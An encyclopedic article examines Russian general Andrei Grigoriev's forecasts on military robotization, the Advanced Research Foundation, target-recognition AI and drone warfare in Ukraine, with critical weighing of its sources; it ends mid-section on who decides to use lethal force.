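# Andrei Grigoriev on artificial intelligence in Russian military systems

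## Who Andrei Grigoriev is and what his foundation does

Andrei Ivanovich Grigoriev (born 30 January 1963) is a retired Russian lieutenant general who took charge of the Advanced Research Foundation in early 2013. The foundation is a state body that funds high-risk defence research, and it is nicknamed "the Russian DARPA" after the research agency of the US Department of Defense. As its head, Grigoriev has spoken publicly about combat robots, software that recognises military targets, and how much a machine may do without a human command. His traceable remarks are few and mostly short, and English readers get them largely through news agencies.

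### Career and appointment

Little is public about Grigoriev's earlier career. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Nearly 100 Targets in Putin’s War Machine* (2022), which announced sanctions on both him and the foundation, states that he studied at technical, military and scientific institutes, served in the Defence Ministry's research institutions and held leadership positions in the ministry. It names no institute and gives no date before 2013. His career in the military's own research system made him an insider in the establishment that the foundation was tasked with shaking up.

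President Vladimir Putin appointed Grigoriev around the end of January 2013. In *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*, an article for the independent newspaper The Moscow Times, Medetsky (2013) reported two very different opinions of Grigoriev. One came from Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, who had campaigned for the foundation the year before. Rogozin said the hardest task had been finding someone with broad enough technical knowledge who was also "a fireball who has a sense for the newest". He credited Grigoriev with some success in creating weapons prototypes, though Medetsky does not name the weapons.

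The other opinion came from Alexander Golts, a well-known defence reporter and a columnist at the same newspaper, who had heard nothing noteworthy about Grigoriev. Both men may have been right, since someone who spends a career in closed military institutes can do good work and leave almost no public trace. But Rogozin's praise is the only account of Grigoriev's engineering record from the time of his appointment, and Rogozin was defending a foundation he had proposed himself.

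Grigoriev probably still headed the foundation in 2026, but the last solid confirmation is from June 2022, when the U.S. Department of the Treasury described him as its Director General and Chairman of the Board. Base's *Andrey Ivanovich Grigoryev*, a page on a website that compiles sanctions data, still listed him as head of the foundation in April 2026. However, that date is when the site last found his name on a sanctions list, and doesn't show that anyone checked his job. The job title is in Ukrainian, so it most likely came from Ukraine's own sanctions entry and may be years old. The page also counts the main American list among the three on which he appears, but reports no match for him in a direct search of that list. Neither source mentions a successor.

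### Why Russia created the foundation

Putin sent the bill for the foundation to parliament in June 2012, and the lower house passed it in first reading in July. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a bulletin from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, dates the founding to October 2012. Rogozin, who presented the bill, told the deputies that the sole purpose was to close a gap with the West in advanced research, after two decades of stagnation in Russian military science and the defence industry. The foundation also advises the country's leaders on where Russia risks falling behind or coming to depend on other powers for its technology.

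Rogozin said in 2013 that the foundation would look for promising ideas and set up a task force for each, with staff from the universities. The task force would spend three to five years finding out whether the idea was feasible, and some of the results could later go to civilian industry. A group that started in 2013 would have finished between 2016 and 2018. In a 2016 interview, at the beginning of that period, Grigoriev forecast that soldiers would become operators of machines. Several bodies oversee the foundation's work, including a board of trustees and a Scientific and Technical Council, but the public accounts do not explain who makes the final decision on a project or how often the foundation stops one that is failing.

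Golts expected little from all this. He told Medetsky that Russia had no community of experts who could identify promising ideas, and that most of its factories had equipment far too old to make new high-tech products. He also doubted that much would reach civilian industry, because defence research is usually secret. He made these predictions before the foundation had an office. No director could have fixed the first two problems with the foundation's budget, because they affected Russian industry as a whole. Secrecy also means, though Golts did not say so, that outsiders learn about a project mainly when the foundation decides to talk about it.

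### Money and staff

The foundation had only 150 million roubles for 2013, and Medetsky reported that it was still looking for premises and more staff. Rogozin wanted the budget to reach at least 3 billion roubles a year (about $100 million at the time) as research picked up.

The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *No reduction in Advanced Research Foundation effectiveness expected despite funding cuts*, dated 23 March and most likely from 2015, that the foundation's planned allocation for that year was 4.5 billion roubles, up from 3.5 billion the year before. If 2015 is right, the budget had grown thirtyfold in two years. The foundation expected to lose ten per cent of the allocation in a general round of cuts, which would have left about 4.05 billion, still more than the previous year. The growth was smaller in dollars because the rouble had lost about half its value in the meantime,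 making 4.5 billion roubles worth about $75 million. No later budget figure has turned up, so these numbers should not be used as an estimate of the foundation's resources in 2026. The available staff figure, 240 people, is undated.

### The Defence Ministry and the comparison with DARPA

The Defence Ministry runs the armed forces and decides which weapons they buy. The foundation answers to the federal government and works at an earlier stage, finding out whether something can be built at all. In March 2018, for instance, it drew up proposals on artificial intelligence standards and submitted them to the ministry, as CNA recorded. Grigoriev can therefore speak with authority about the robots his foundation is trying to build, but he cannot commit the army to ordering them or set the rules under which soldiers would use them.

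In practice the separation is far from complete. In a sanctions notice, the U.S. Department of the Treasury listed among the foundation's trustees Aleksey Krivoruchko, then a deputy defence minister, and Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, the state corporation that holds much of the Russian arms industry. Rogozin was on the board too. The board therefore included both the people who would buy the foundation's results and those who would manufacture them. The Treasury also alleged that the foundation collaborated on projects supported by the GRU, Russian military intelligence, including tools that use artificial intelligence to predict behaviour, and that it worked on others probably meant for a psychological warfare unit. The notice gives no evidence for this, as is normal for such documents, so the claim remains an accusation, though one made by a government with access to intelligence.

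CNA calls the foundation only "roughly analogous" to DARPA, which seems about right. Both rely on outside researchers and back ideas that may well fail, for a few years at a time. But DARPA's budget in the mid-2010s was a little under $3 billion a year, about thirty times Rogozin's target of $100 million. Lower Russian salaries narrow the gap in work done, but by far less than a factor of thirty. DARPA, founded in 1958, had also spent half a century building up contacts with universities and companies, which is more or less the community of experts that Golts thought Russia lacked. Like the foundation, DARPA has to persuade the armed services to adopt what it develops, but it belongs to the Department of Defense, as they do.

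### How far to trust the record

Grigoriev speaks as a state official about programmes that he runs and needs money for. He usually speaks through state news agencies. English versions often include only a sentence or two of quotation within an agency's summary, and the full Russian text can be hard to find. Where "autonomous" appears in English, the original Russian may have meant a machine that directs itself, or only one with nobody on board. "Robotization", Grigoriev's own word for machines taking over combat tasks from soldiers, covers both remotely controlled and self-directing machines, so a forecast of robotization is not necessarily a forecast of weapons that choose their own targets.

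Vitaly Davydov, a deputy director general, told TASS that the budget cut would delay some current projects and the start of new ones, but that he expected no substantial loss of effectiveness. TASS put the reassurance in its headline, but the admission of delays is more believable, because an official has little to gain by inventing it. A careless summary could present Davydov's statements as the position of the foundation or of Grigoriev.

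Western documents are of limited help. CNA works from Russian-language open sources, and the only footnote in its profile of the foundation cites the foundation's own website. Where the profile agrees with an official Russian statement, both may well come from the same text. The Treasury wrote its announcement to justify sanctions, so it had a reason to stress the foundation's importance, as does the foundation itself.

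Grigoriev's statements are therefore decent evidence of what his foundation was working on at a given date, or what it wanted others to think it was working on. They are much weaker evidence that a machine performed as he described, and hardly any evidence of what the army would later do with it.

Grigoriev's surname has several Latin spellings because the Russian original contains a soft sign, for which the Latin alphabet has no letter. Lursoft's *Andrey Ivanovich GRIGORYEV*, a Latvian company's copy of the American sanctions entry, lists Grigoryev, Grigoriev and Grigor'ev, with the first name as Andrey, Andrei or Andrej. Base adds the Ukrainian form Hryhoriev. His patronymic, Ivanovich, is the best way to tell him from namesakes.

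His organisation also goes by several names. Lursoft's *ADVANCED RESEARCH FOUNDATION* gives the Russian name as Fond Perspektivnykh Issledovaniy, hence the initials FPI. The Moscow Times wrote "Foundation for Advanced Research", CNA shortens the name to ARF, and TASS has used both "Advanced Research Foundation" and "Advanced Research Fund". A search using only one spelling of his name and one name for the foundation will miss some of the few available sources.

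### Autonomy and the human in the loop

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine carries out a task without a human command at that step. A machine can have plenty of autonomy in one task and none in the next. For example, a small armed drone patrolling a road may hold its course and avoid trees by itself. When a vehicle comes into view, its software may compare the camera image with examples it has learned and label the object a truck. This is target recognition. Someone or something must still decide whether the truck is a legitimate target and whether to attack it now.

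The "loop" is the cycle that runs from detecting something to acting on it, and the usual vocabulary describes where the human stands in relation to that cycle:

- **In the loop:** the drone reports the truck to its operator and waits. If the operator does not approve the strike, nothing happens.
- **On the loop:** the drone selects the truck and begins its attack while the operator watches. The operator can call it off, but if he does nothing the strike goes ahead.
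- **Out of the loop:** once someone has launched the drone, no person takes part. It finds the truck, decides to attack and attacks.

If a distracted operator fails to respond, a strike can go ahead when the operator is on the loop, but not when the operator is in the loop.

Real systems don't fit neatly into these categories. An operator may select the truck on a screen and let the drone fly the last few hundred metres by itself. He is in the loop because he approved that use of force, even though the final approach is autonomous. Or the software may present thirty labelled vehicles an hour to someone who has two seconds for each, and who is formally in the loop but contributes very little. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone programmed to turn back stays under human control in the sense that matters, while one programmed to carry on and choose a target no longer has its operator in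 the loop.

Something of this last kind may already have happened. According to *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, a drone with no connection to its original operator chose its own targets in the Zaporizhzhia area on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. If the account is correct, nobody was in or on the loop when the drone struck, though the mention of an "original operator" suggests that a person had controlled it earlier in the flight.

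Grigoriev calls the soldier of the future an "operator". The word could describe either a person who steers one machine by joystick and fires its gun himself, or a person who supervises twenty machines and steps in only when something goes wrong.

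## His forecast that soldiers will become operators of machines

In an interview with RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, on 6 July 2016, Grigoriev described how he expected future wars to be fought. The state broadcaster RT reported the interview in English the same day in *War machine* (2016). Other English versions, such as Lifeboat Foundation's *Era of conventional wars over*, quote RT, so they do not independently confirm its wording.

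He expected "a greater robotization" of war, with "operators and machines" doing the fighting instead of soldiers shooting at each other. Powerful robot units would fight on land, in the air, at sea, under water and in outer space. They would belong to large reconnaissance-strike systems, which are networks that link sensors, command posts and weapons so that an army can quickly attack whatever it detects. The soldier "would gradually turn into an operator" and leave the battlefield. That amounts to four predictions:

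1. Machines take over the fighting.
2. The soldier leaves the battlefield and controls machines from somewhere else.
3. Networks of unmanned systems decide wars.
4. The change is gradual.

The prediction about networks has the weakest support in the text. RT paraphrased Grigoriev as saying that unmanned combat systems would determine future warfare, which could mean that they will win wars or only that they will shape how armies fight. RT's headline also goes further than he did by claiming that robots will replace soldiers, when he said in his own words that soldiers' jobs would change.

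Grigoriev gave no date for any of this, so his forecast cannot be checked against a particular year. Other Russian forecasters did give dates. In *Russian Robotics*, a study for the US Army, Thomas (2021) cites a forecast, published in a Russian army journal in 2017, that robots would make up 30 per cent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025.

In the remarks RT quoted, he also did not say whether the machines would choose their own targets. Directly after those remarks, RT described Unicum, a software package that distributes roles among up to ten robots and picks one as leader. Unicum came from a different organisation, the United Instrument Manufacturing Corporation, and RT did not quote him on it, so the description does not show what he forecast. According to Thomas, a human operator remains responsible for attacking the targets that Unicum finds.

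### What the foundation meant by a robot

Igor Denisov, one of Grigoriev's deputies, had defined the word nine months earlier, in an interview with radio station Ekho Moskvy on 12 October 2015. According to Thomas, his definition covered remote-controlled platforms, systems that make decisions automatically, and systems that make decisions without full knowledge of their surroundings. Robots therefore include both a tracked vehicle that a soldier steers by radio and a machine that finds its own way through a ruined town.

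Oleg Martyanov took part in the same interview, and one of the two men added that an ideal robot would think and solve tasks like a person, but that military systems could not yet do this and still worked under human control. In March 2016 a group of Russian experts likewise described remotely controlled devices as the most common kind of combat robot. Denisov's definition shows how the foundation's leadership was using the word "robot" in the months before Grigoriev spoke of "robot units", though it is not Grigoriev's own definition.

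The humanoid robot that Grigoriev announced in 2015 was meant to work in extremely dangerous conditions while a human controlled it from a safe place. On 8 June he told RIA Novosti that the robot, then under development at the foundation, would learn to run and clear an obstacle course by the end of the year, as The Moscow Times (2015) reported. He also said that the foundation had finished a project on a computer interface for controlling robots by thought. RT later called the humanoid a "cyborg", which is misleading because a cyborg is part living organism and this robot was a machine.

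In The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers*, probably from 2013, a representative of the foundation had already described a project to withdraw people as far as possible from enemy fire and give them control of robots fighting in their place. The project was due to be put into practice after 2020. Grigoriev's 2016 forecast was therefore close to describing work that his own organisation was paying for. Atherton's *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (2020) reported that Grigoriev's deputy, Vitaly Davydov, repeated the idea in April 2020.

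### Plans that still included soldiers

In the same 2016 interview, Grigoriev said that people would have a role on the battlefield until robotized warfare became a reality. Work was continuing on the second version of Ratnik, the Russian infantryman's combat equipment, and the foundation was already looking for its successor. The new project, Legionnaire, was to include new firearms, new communications and better protection against bullets and shrapnel.

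The Legionnaire project suggests that Grigoriev expected Russian infantry to be under fire well into the 2020s at least, since body armour takes years to design and then stays in service for many more. He therefore seems to have chosen the word "gradually" in his forecast deliberately.

His remarks on choosing personnel are harder to interpret, because the project he described would make sense whether or not he still believed in his forecast. According to TASS's *Hi-tech firm to create new system of psycho-physical selection for Russian Army*, he announced on 30 July 2020 a project, due to start in 2021, to test the "psycho-physical functions" on which a military specialist's work depends. The tests would cover conditions ranging from long, monotonous work to instant decisions under stress and a threat to life. Testing for monotonous work would suit the selection of operators, who watch screens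 for hours. But an infantryman also faces a threat to life, and Grigoriev mentioned neither robots nor operators.

### Drones and the fighting in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war in which both armies use huge numbers of unmanned machines. The war is by far the best test of the forecast yet, but most of the available figures come from Ukraine, which has an obvious stake in what they show.

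Drones now cause most Russian losses. In September 2026 they killed or wounded 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers whom Ukraine counted as casualties, or about 70 per cent, according to Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put the share at about 95 per cent in an interview summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*. Figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record Russian casualties in October* (2026) imply a lower share of a little over 60 per cent, with 27,829 drone casualties for 1–25 October and average total losses of about 1,755 a day.

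The figures of 60 to 70 per cent are more credible than Fedorov's, because the ministry says it has video of every drone hit it counts. They are still rough, because they compare recorded hits with a Ukrainian estimate of all Russian losses. Ukrainian units also have a reason to film as many hits as possible, since confirmed hits earn them points they can spend on equipment.

Even if the figure is 60 per cent, Grigoriev was largely right that operators and machines would do the fighting. Pilots steer many of these drones by watching through the camera. Some drones also carry recognition software. If the account of the strike near Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is correct, at least one drone killed people with no operator involved, exactly ten years after the interview.

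In the published quotations, Grigoriev spoke as if operators and machines would replace soldiers on the battlefield, and he did not foresee that soldiers would remain there as the operators' main targets, as has happened in Ukraine. Drones have done more to remove tanks than soldiers. Rushton cites a Ukrainian military spokesman who said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults because drones could reach anything within 20 kilometres of the front. In 2016, RT had expected Russia's newest tank, the Armata, to become the deadliest unmanned ground vehicle ever.

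### Robots on the ground

Infantry work on the ground, so ground robots are a stricter test of whether machines can replace them than aircraft are. Farrell (2026), citing Defence Ministry data, reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were supply runs.

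In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and only 2 per cent are combat. If that combat share held for the whole army, roughly 600 of October's missions would have been combat. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly take over labour and add little killing power. That labour is dangerous, however. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out alive after travelling 64 kilometres. Here robotization kept people away from enemy fire, as Grigoriev said it would, but the machines were carrying supplies and evacuating soldiers.

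Robots have also carried out attacks. In the spring of 2026 they captured a Russian position, and that September Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps used ground robots with grenade launchers to clear positions and then blow themselves up inside the shelters, according to Mukhina (2026), in *New Vivaldi tactic*. The most ambitious attempt came near Lyman in the autumn, when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported that no soldiers went with them and that Russian drones stopped the attack. Axe thinks the defeat matters little, since Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. One may, but infantry still have most of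 their work to do after they reach a trench.

*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, explains why such attacks are hard to repeat. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks and cannot climb, jump or wade as a person can. Most also need a constant link to an operator. Jamming, weather and hills can interrupt a radio link. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it limits the robot's range and a blast can cut it. A self-driving robot would avoid this problem, but driving across a battlefield takes a great deal of computing power. An onboard computer makes the robot more expensive, and a remote one again requires a vulnerable link. RAND expected robots to have their greatest effect in support roles for the foreseeable future.

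The point about driving has weakened a little since RAND published it in April. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that in November a Ukrainian ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. But its crew had scanned the route beforehand, which an assault seldom allows, and they still watched for mines and drones.

### Who still holds the ground

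Grigoriev's prediction that soldiers would leave the battlefield has been his least accurate. Russia still sends large numbers of infantry forward on foot. Ukraine's Defence Ministry put Russian losses in October 2026 at 54,400 dead and wounded, the highest for any month of the full-scale war. The exact number is open to doubt, but an army that had turned its soldiers into operators could not lose men at anything like that rate.

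Ukraine has a stronger reason than Russia to replace its infantry, because it has fewer people. In February, Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line. Fedorov believes sensors, automatic machine-gun turrets and drones could replace much of the infantry there.

Serving commanders are more doubtful. Oleh Apostol, who commands Ukraine's air assault forces, said in November that without infantry nobody could clear the front edge, advance or hold a line, as reported in 24 Канал's *Без піхоти ніхто нічого не зможе зробити* (2026). Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads a brigade of unmanned systems and would gain from the opposite view, also called the idea of drones fighting without infantry an illusion. In 24 Канал's *Основним капіталом є людина* (2026), he predicted that people would determine the course of the war for at least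 another five to ten years. An instructor of Ukrainian paratroopers explained in an AFP report carried as eNCA's *'People, not robots'* (2026) that a unit holds territory only when people are standing on it.

Moving a soldier to a control post does not necessarily free him for other work either. RAND notes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. However, the operator survives when the enemy destroys the machine.

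### Networks and the pace of change

Grigoriev's description of reconnaissance-strike systems is close to how both armies now fight. Ukrainian units use some drones to find targets and others to attack them, and they log missions and hits in a shared software system called Delta. Bidochko reports that officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps told interviewers that a shared live picture lets them coordinate units directly, without waiting for approval through the chain of command.

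Such networks may not decide wars. When both sides have them, neither can move troops near the front without being seen, and so far the result looks more like a stalemate than a decisive win for either side. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukrainian forces retook 96.2 square kilometres in October 2026, only 10.4 more than Russia captured that month.

Grigoriev's forecast of a gradual change was a safe one, but the change has not been steady. Robots in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade delivered 30 tonnes of supplies a month in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a month a year later. Russian forces then adapted, and near Kupiansk, robots that used to last 12 to 15 missions now last three or four, according to a unit commander in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026).

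The process can even reverse. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff separately counts only 3,213 since 2022, so the larger number may include robots that were damaged and later repaired.

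## What he and his foundation want AI to recognise and control

Grigoriev has said very little in public about artificial intelligence. No remark of his on image recognition or on machines that control themselves has turned up, though a Russian newspaper or the foundation's website may well have one. He came closest in June 2015, when he spoke to RIA Novosti about controlling robots by thought, but that remark concerned how a person commands a machine, not what the machine could do alone. His 2016 forecast did not settle what machines could do alone either.

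In 2016 Grigoriev described a war of operators and machines. In September 2021 Chatham House, a research institute in London, wrote that AI might lead to fully autonomous Russian combat systems, and that some strategists even foresaw a war without "soldiers shooting at each other on the battlefield". The quoted words are almost certainly Grigoriev's from 2016, but Chatham House did not name him, and the context makes them look like a forecast of autonomous weapons.

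His deputy, Vitaly Davydov, went further, telling RIA Novosti on 21 April 2020 that robots could act "faster, more accurately and more selectively than people", as Atherton reported. To be more selective than a soldier, a robot needs some way to tell which objects are targets, so this looks like a strong claim about recognition. There is no evidence that Grigoriev shares Davydov's view.

### The 2018 proposal to the Defence Ministry

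The foundation's best-known statement on the subject dates from March 2018, when it proposed that the Defence Ministry standardise the development of AI along four lines. Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, lists them without defining them, so the descriptions here give the usual meaning of each term:

- Image recognition assigns the objects in a photograph, video or radar image to classes. Target recognition is its main military use.
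- Speech recognition turns spoken words into text or commands. An army could use it to transcribe intercepted radio traffic, or to let a soldier direct a robot while keeping both hands on his rifle.
- Control of autonomous military systems covers the software with which a machine plans a route, avoids obstacles and coordinates with other machines.
- Information support for a weapon's life cycle means keeping and analysing data on a weapon from design to scrapping, for example to predict when an engine part will fail.

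Bendett credits the proposal to the foundation and names no speaker. As director, Grigoriev presumably approved it, but there is no evidence that he presented it himself.

Without common standards, companies cannot easily use each other's training images, since one may label a picture "armoured vehicle" while another labels it by model. And if each company tests its software on its own images, the ministry cannot tell whose is better. The foundation could only suggest a remedy. Bendett reports that the ministry had also announced a competition for robotics designers, with special attention to machine vision and machine learning. The United Instrument Manufacturing Corporation, which developed Unicum, was leading another AI project with more than 30 private companies. Funding was limited, and Bendett put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at probably about 700 million roubles, or $12.5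 million.

The line on autonomous systems is the vaguest of the four, partly because Russian specialists distinguish "automation" from "intellectualization", as Zysk (2023) explains in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*. Automation includes remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, which Russia has worked on since Soviet times. Intellectualization adds machine learning and the ability to adapt to a changing situation. A standard for controlling autonomous systems could therefore apply to a fairly ordinary autopilot or to a robot that learns. The Russian military dictionary does not resolve this ambiguity, because its definition of AI includes both recognising information and automatically issuing commands.

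### How recognition works and why it fails

Recognition software learns from labelled examples. People collect thousands of images and label what each one contains, such as a tank, a truck or an empty field. A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, turns each image into a score for every possible label. At first the scores are more or less random. A training program compares them with the correct labels, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Eventually the network gives high "tank" scores to tanks that were not in the training images, if they look enough like the tanks in those images.

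The software alerts the operator when an object's score exceeds a set threshold. If an object scores 0.83 for "tank", the operator gets an alert if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9. A lower threshold finds more of the real tanks but also causes more false alarms. Objects that score 0.83 may turn out to be tanks much less than 83 per cent of the time, so the score is not a dependable probability.

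The network identifies a tank only by visual patterns. Netting and branches break up a tank's outline, and its score can fall below the threshold. A good plywood or inflatable decoy has the right outline and scores high. A network trained on summer footage may miss a vehicle in snow, or mistake a snow-covered shed for one. Chatham House says that AI may fail in surroundings unlike those of its training. It therefore took Russia's tests of new weapons in Syria and Ukraine seriously, since they supply data for training new algorithms. More data should help a lot with snow but less with decoys, because the enemy can study the software's mistakes and build a better decoy.

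Even software with low error rates produces mostly false alerts when targets are rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The software detects 95 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of everything else. On average it produces 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alerts and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 false ones. About two in three alerts are wrong, although the software classifies about 98 per cent of the objects correctly.

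| Invented case, 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 10 targets, higher threshold: 80% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 8 | 5 | 38% | 2 |
| 200 targets, 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 190 | 16 | 8% | 10 |

A higher threshold removes most of the false alerts, but the software then misses four times as many targets. The software is equally good in the first and last cases, but its alerts are far more trustworthy in the last because there are more targets to find. A developer's quoted detection rate of 95 per cent is therefore little help in predicting how the software would perform over a village with two military trucks in it.

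### Nerekhta and Marker

The foundation tested this kind of software on two unmanned ground vehicles. It used Nerekhta, designed by the arms manufacturer Degtyarev Plant (Interfax, 2018), to test how a ground robot could work with other ground robots and with drones. According to Chatham House, it used the other vehicle, Marker, to test computer vision, autonomous movement and navigation, and swarming, in which a group of machines coordinates its own actions. Together, the two robots covered the proposal's lines on image recognition and autonomous control.

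A test bed carries cameras, computers and software that engineers can replace after each trial, and it can be useful even if the army never buys it. Kalashnikov told Interfax that its Soratnik robot would not go into serial production but that other robots could use its design solutions. A lack of orders therefore doesn't show that a test bed failed, which makes it hard to judge from outside. Bendett and Chatham House describe what the foundation tested on Nerekhta and Marker but give no figures for how well the robots recognised objects or how often a person had to step in.

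The army's working equipment was far behind such tests. In 2018 Russia sent the Uran-9, an armoured robot the size of a small tank, to Syria, where it repeatedly lost communications and could not fire effectively while moving. A robot that could navigate by itself would have coped better with the lost link, so the foundation was at least working on the right problem. But three years later, Chatham House found that all of Russia's unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles were still remotely operated, apart from experimental prototypes.

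### Drones that lock on to a target

The war in Ukraine moved the work from ground robots to drones, and at first from recognising targets to the simpler task of tracking them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an American assessment dated 2 June 2025, concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. Both did have drones with machine vision. The operator picks a target on a screen, the drone stores an image of it, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the target moves or jamming cuts the radio link.

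Lock-on software only has to find the part of each new picture that matches the object in the last one. It doesn't have to identify the object as a tank, and because a person has already found the target, the problem of rare targets largely disappears. This is probably why lock-on reached the front first.

Russian machine vision still worked unevenly. Russia introduced it in the second half of 2023 with the Lancet-3, a drone that can circle over an area before diving at a target. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War also noted that the available footage did not show Lancets going after camouflaged targets. This is weak evidence because armies choose which videos to release, although they usually choose ones that show successes.

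Ukrainian developers had similar trouble. One manufacturer, who had been testing these drones for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". His drones had difficulty following moving targets, and the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies turned instead to drones on fibre-optic cables, which do not need to recognise targets.

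### The foundation's claims in 2026

In May 2026, Alexander Filippov, who heads the foundation's AI centre, said it was paying special attention to computer vision combined with navigation by landscape, according to www1.ru's *Drones begin to be equipped with computer vision technologies* (2026). With the foundation's support, one developer had written a neural network algorithm that let a drone hit a moving target without a satellite signal. Filippov also named swarms as a main trend. He judged them by how closely the drones coordinate and whether the group can finish its task after losing some drones.

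Navigation by landscape means comparing the view from a camera with stored pictures of the ground. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of it in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons. An ordinary camera and a small, cheap computer can now do the job, and developers can move the system from one aircraft to another.

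The claim about moving targets is believable but modest. Russian drones were already locking on to targets in 2023, and an operator may still have chosen the target even if the drone works without satellites. If the algorithm works reliably, it would improve on what the Ukrainian manufacturer described a year earlier. In his reported remarks, Filippov does not name the drone or the developer, or give a hit rate.

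The foundation is one of many organisations doing this work. The Ukrainian investigation traced patents for automatically recognising military vehicles to a group of inventors that includes Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. It also found that the drone maker Albatross told the Defence Ministry in 2023 about talks with a separate team of developers on a guidance system for small attack drones.

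CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by a Washington research centre written about four years into the full-scale war, suggests that the foundation's approach may not be the most productive. It found that successful Russian drones often begin with volunteers and civilian engineers, and that the state pays for mass production once a design has worked in combat. Companies that sell to both civilian and military customers do best with AI, because they have more data and can keep retraining their software. The foundation, by contrast, was set up to pick its ideas in advance, though Filippov's mention of an outside developer suggests that it has access to some of these people.

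CSIS rates Russian progress more highly than the Institute for the Study of War did in 2025. It describes this progress as "functional independence at the tactical edge", meaning that individual drones can navigate and attack without outside help, although the wider command system remains far from autonomous. It thinks one type, the V2U, has probably been fully autonomous in combat. The two assessments are compatible because the Institute's was about use at scale. CSIS also found that American companies made 57 per cent of the processors among the 705 AI-related components it identified in Russian unmanned systems.

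### The data and the common classifier

In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War argued that Russia would need a large shared system for storing and analysing data from the front before its drones could learn to distinguish targets by themselves. Russia has since started to build something like it. On 29 June 2026 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told war correspondents that a common data store for training neural networks already existed and was filling up from data centres that the army was installing in all its groups of forces. Zvezda (2026), the armed forces' television channel, reported his remarks in *Белоусов заявил, что ВС РФ создают витрину данных*. He said that drones mainly used AI for image recognition with automatic target lock and for navigation, which correspond roughly to two of the foundation's four lines from 2018.

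CNews (2026) reported in *Российским производителям БПЛА открыли доступ к военным данным* that by 12 October the ministry had opened a service that lets drone manufacturers train their networks on combat recordings, and that 40 companies had registered. The service checks the companies' work against a "single unified classifier" for recognition data, the sort of standard the foundation had asked for eight years earlier. It is unknown whether the ministry took the idea from the foundation, and the war would have given it reason enough to want such a standard anyway.

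The reported checks cover completeness and format. They would catch a missing or wrongly formatted label, but a company could pass them with software that still mistakes decoys for tanks. The recordings also come from the current war, so a network trained on them may work well over the fields of eastern Ukraine but much worse in a different landscape or against an army with other vehicles.

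## Who decides to use lethal force

No public statement by Grigoriev has turned up, in Russian or English, on whether a human must make the decision to fire. The closest is his forecast of 6 July 2016 about "operators and machines". As *War machine* quoted it, the forecast did not specify what the soldier would still have to approve.

The word "operator" could mean a person who approves each shot, one who supervises many machines, or one who only launches a machine and finds out later what it hit. In remarks reported by The Moscow Times, a representative of the foundation was equally vague in 2013 about the "control" a human would have over the robots. It is therefore unclear whether Grigoriev supports or opposes weapons that kill without human approval.

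### Davydov's robotic "brothers"

When writers quote the foundation's view, they most often use a remark from April 2020 about robots being faster, more accurate and more selective than people. It began, "Living fighters will gradually begin to be replaced by their robotic 'brothers'". Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, attributes the remark to the foundation's deputy director without naming him, but Atherton confirms that the speaker was Vitaly Davydov.

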